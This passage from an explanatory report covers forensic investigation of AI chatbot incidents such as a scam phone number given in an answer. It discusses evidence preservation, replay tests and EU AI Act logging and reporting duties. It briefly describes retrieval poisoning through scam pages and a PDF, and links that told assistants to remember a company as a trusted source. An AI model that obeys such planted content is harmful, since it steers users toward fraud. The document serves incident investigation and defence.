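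### Evidence that disappears, and evidence out of reach

Investigators of ordinary computers collect the most short-lived evidence first. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a similar "order of volatility" for AI systems, from the quickest to disappear to the most durable:

1. the memory of the chips running the model
2. the assembled context
3. messages in transit between the system and its tools
4. the working memory of the surrounding software
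5. logs
6. the document store
7. records of an agent's actions, and its stored memory
8. the model's weights
9. the training data and the records of how the maker used it

The investigator should start with the most short-lived evidence within reach, even if something more durable would be more revealing.

The first few kinds of evidence in this order usually survive only if a company was recording them before the incident. The weights and training data last much longer but usually stay with the model's maker. As Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out, the party first affected often has the least access to the evidence that could best explain the cause. In Farah's case, the companies held nearly all the evidence about the loss of the money.

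For answers that use web search, the list should also include the source page, which a scammer can rewrite or delete at any time. ChatGPT gave the same number that Google had given Alex Rivlin, and many of the pages ChatGPT cited for it seem to have since disappeared. A victim or other outsider can save a public page without a company's permission, and should do that first.

Outsiders also can't tell whether they are testing the same model. In the financial example, the regulator saves transcripts and the version name the company reported, then learns that the model has since been updated. Unlike an investigator with a preserved hard disk, the regulator has no copy of the model to go back and examine.

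Model version attestation would address part of this problem by linking an answer to the exact system that produced it. For example, the chatbot could give Farah a signed receipt with the time, a code for the model version, and hashes of the answer and its context. But an ordinary signature would show only which version the company named, not which one its computers ran.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe what attestation should achieve but don't provide a working design. They call their investigation workflow "a first scaffold, not a validated standard", because nobody has yet tested it on a collection of real cases.

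### What a victim or journalist can save

An outsider can still preserve useful evidence, preferably on the day of the incident:

- The whole conversation. A shared link is better than a screenshot, which is easy to edit and may omit a number that the user pasted in earlier. The link may stop working, so the user should archive it too.
- The sources panel for the answer that first gave the false number. A panel from a later answer may belong to a different search.
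- The time and time zone, the product, any model name on the screen, the user's country, and whether search and memory were on.
- Every page in the sources panel, and any other page that a search for the exact number turns up. A public web archive provides independent evidence of the date, and a locally saved file may preserve content that the archive misses.
- Repeated answers to the original question, each from a new conversation with memory turned off.

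Suppose a journalist asks the question ten times with web search and ten times without it. If the false number appears eight times with search and never without it, the chatbot probably retrieved it. If the number appears about as often without search, the model may have learned it or may keep inventing the same one.

The victim should also complain quickly, give the conversation's identifier and ask the company to preserve the logs. Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend requesting records early because a later model update can make the answer harder to reproduce. Before publishing a conversation, the victim should remove personal details but keep an unedited copy.

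### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act has the most relevant logging and reporting rules, but most of them cover only "high-risk" AI systems. The table compares these rules with two others and applies each to Farah's case.

| Rule | Who it covers | Start date | Does it cover Farah's case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26: logs | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | December 2027 or August 2028 | Probably not |
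| AI Act, Article 73: incident reports | Providers of high-risk systems | August 2026, with little practical effect yet | Probably not |
| AI Act, Article 55: incident reports | Makers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | August 2025 | Only if the harm is "serious" |
| California's frontier AI law | Developers of the largest models | January 2026 | No |
| OECD common reporting framework | Anyone who chooses to use it | Voluntary | It could describe the case but doesn't require a report |

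#### Logs

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act as the EU amended it in July 2026. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates, but for most systems the article doesn't specify what to record.

Article 12 is more specific about logs for remote biometric identification, such as searching for a face in a database. Those logs must include when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who checked the result. Article 12 does not list equivalent records for a chatbot, such as its search queries and the pages it retrieved. Even a high-risk chatbot might therefore comply without saving the page that led to a false answer.

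Articles 19 and 26 require providers (the companies that develop a system or put their name on it) and deployers (the organisations that use it) to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. Authorities can request the logs from providers under Article 21 but must keep them confidential. None of these articles gives a victim or journalist a right to see the logs.

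#### Reports of serious incidents

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident to national authorities. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, the provider must do so immediately after establishing that the system caused, or probably caused, the incident. The deadline is normally 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, but it is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider can file an incomplete report first.

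The law requires a causal link between the AI system and the harm. If Farah's chatbot counted as high-risk, its provider could establish that link from the conversation and her bank statement, without knowing where the number came from. The provider must then investigate, and must tell the authorities before changing the system in any way that could affect later findings about the cause. It should therefore run a removal test on a copy of the document store.

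The July 2026 amendment postponed the logging rules until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, and until 2 August 2028 for those in products such as medical devices. Article 73 is in a different chapter, which still follows the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026, according to Holistic AI's *Article 113*. But the amendment also postponed the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk. High-risk systems already on the market when those rules take effect will mostly remain exempt unless their design changes significantly. Article 73 therefore probably has little practical effect yet.

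Even after these dates, an airline's customer-service chatbot will probably not count as high-risk. The National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples of high-risk uses. AI can also be high-risk as a safety component of a regulated product, but under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), functions intended solely for user assistance, service efficiency or convenience don't qualify.

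The size of the loss matters too. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes "serious harm to property", but many of the definition's terms are undefined or vague (DLA Piper, 2025). Rivlin's $768 loss might not count under the Act. It would count as harm under the OECD's definition of an AI incident, which doesn't require harm to property to be serious.

#### General-purpose models

Article 55 applies to makers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models, whether or not the chatbot is high-risk. As act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains, these companies must track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. The Commission has said that reporting an incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing, which gives companies one less reason not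 to report.

Companies can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with this duty. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) summarises the code's reporting rules. A company that signs the code must report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The report must include the chain of events and a root cause analysis. Signatories must also watch media reports and incident databases for possible incidents, so a company's investigation could start from a journalist's wrong diagnosis.

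The code may require more explanation than companies can give. Ezell and colleagues noted that its third draft called for the chain of events only "as far as it is reconstructable". At the time, the EU had not explained how to do a root cause analysis or what information to use. A company that had already deleted the retrieved pages might reconstruct little of that chain.

The code sets the same kind of threshold for harm. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes reporting deadlines for serious damage to property, but not for every financial loss. One person losing $768 to a scam number would therefore probably not trigger a report, though many people losing their savings to one might.

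#### An order to preserve records

The July 2026 amendment also strengthened the AI Office's powers over chatbots that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and over AI systems in very large search engines. The Office can order a company to explain its system, give access to it and retain data, and it can act on a complaint before it opens a formal investigation. These powers probably cover both ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews.

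This is close to what Farah needs, but the Office can use these powers only to enforce the AI Act. A false phone number doesn't necessarily break the Act, and the Office can't use the information it collects for other purposes, such as helping Farah recover her money. For AI systems in very large search engines, the Office is supposed to look first at the risk assessments and audits that another EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires.

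#### California and the OECD

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. These include catastrophic harm, or injury after someone steals a model's weights. An AI answer that gives a scam phone number falls far below that threshold.

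The OECD's common reporting framework gives governments and organisations a shared format for describing incidents. The European Commission (2025) said in its draft guidance on Article 73 that monitoring under the AI Act seeks to align with the OECD's work wherever possible. Reports in a shared format are easier to compare, but they can't include a search log that the company never saved.

### Objections to wider logging and disclosure

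Privacy is the hardest objection to answer. To be sure of saving Farah's conversation, a company has to save everyone's, including questions about illnesses, debts and divorces. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that privacy rules and confidentiality agreements can prevent companies from keeping some logs or sharing them with investigators. Some business customers have agreements that the AI company will keep no logs by default. Ezell and colleagues suggest limiting who can get these agreements, because without logs an incident may be impossible to investigate fully.

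Deleting records after a short time unless someone complains reduces the privacy risk, but it helps only victims who complain before the deletion. A company could help by putting a "preserve this conversation" button beside each answer. A false complaint would do little harm, since it would only delay the deletion of one conversation.

Disclosing the records of one incident raises fewer privacy problems than storing everyone's conversations. Farah can consent to an investigator reading her own conversation, and the PDF that caused the chatbot's error was already public. To learn how many others received the same number, the investigator could ask the company to search its logs and report only the total.

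Companies also have trade secrets to protect, such as their system prompts, ranking methods and training data. Ezell and colleagues propose secure access programmes, in which investigators work on the company's premises or through a restricted interface. In Farah's case, the company could release the retrieved text and the page's address without revealing why the page ranked where it did.

Sealed access requires the public to trust findings it can't check. Ezell and colleagues also warn that regulators may lack the technical expertise to analyse incidents in depth, and that there is no dedicated, secure system for sharing this kind of evidence. They suggest publishing part of the data or reporting regularly on trends. An investigator could also publish the tests and their results, such as how often the false number appeared with and without a particular page, even if the full logs stay sealed.

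Cost is a weaker objection for large companies, which can afford to store the records, though reviewing complaints and supervising investigators could cost more than storage. A small business that runs a chatbot would find these costs harder to afford, so it might reasonably log only answers that contain phone numbers or payment links.

Disclosure could also help scammers by showing which pages got into AI answers and how those pages ranked. Scammers can already learn some of this by questioning a chatbot, but full ranking records would make it easier. An investigator can wait to publish until the search engine has removed the page, write the page's address so that it can't be clicked, and leave the ranking details in the sealed file. The public needs to know that the chatbot retrieved the number from a fraudulent PDF, and the investigator can report that without explaining how to make one.

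### Wording for an incident report

Reports should state the route and the intent separately, with evidence and a confidence level for each. The following wording would work for most cases:

> The AI system [made up / misquoted / accurately repeated] the false statement, which came from [entry point]. Evidence: [records or tests]. Confidence: [high / medium / low]. The person who published the source [was / was not] trying to influence AI systems, or their purpose is unknown. Evidence: [records, statements or content]. Confidence: [high / medium / low].

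If the system made the statement up, the entry point is generation and the report can leave out the second part. If the investigator can't determine the route, the report should state that in the first part.

Investigators should rate their confidence in a finding "high" if the evidence directly supports it and they have tested the main alternatives. They should rate it "medium" if the evidence fits the finding much better than the alternatives but an important record or test is missing, and "low" if the finding is only somewhat more likely than the alternatives. If the evidence doesn't favour any explanation, they should write "unknown" in the report and name the record that could settle the question.

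This is how the wording would apply to three cases:

| Case | Route | Intent |
|---|---|---|
| Farah's airline number | Accurate repetition of a retrieved PDF; the number appeared in 19 of 20 replays with the excerpt and none without it. High confidence | Unknown; the PDF doesn't show whether its author was targeting AI systems |
| Rivlin's cruise number | Probably accurate repetition of a web page; the same number appeared in ChatGPT and on a forum. Medium confidence | Unknown; nobody has published an examination of the pages behind the answer |
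| Microsoft's "Summarize with AI" links | Unknown; Microsoft didn't measure how often the instructions changed later answers | An attempt to influence AI systems; the links told assistants to remember a company as a trusted source. High confidence |

A news story needs a shorter version. For Rivlin's case, it could say, "Google's AI gave him a scammer's phone number, which it probably found on a web page. It is not known whether the scammers were trying to fool AI systems."
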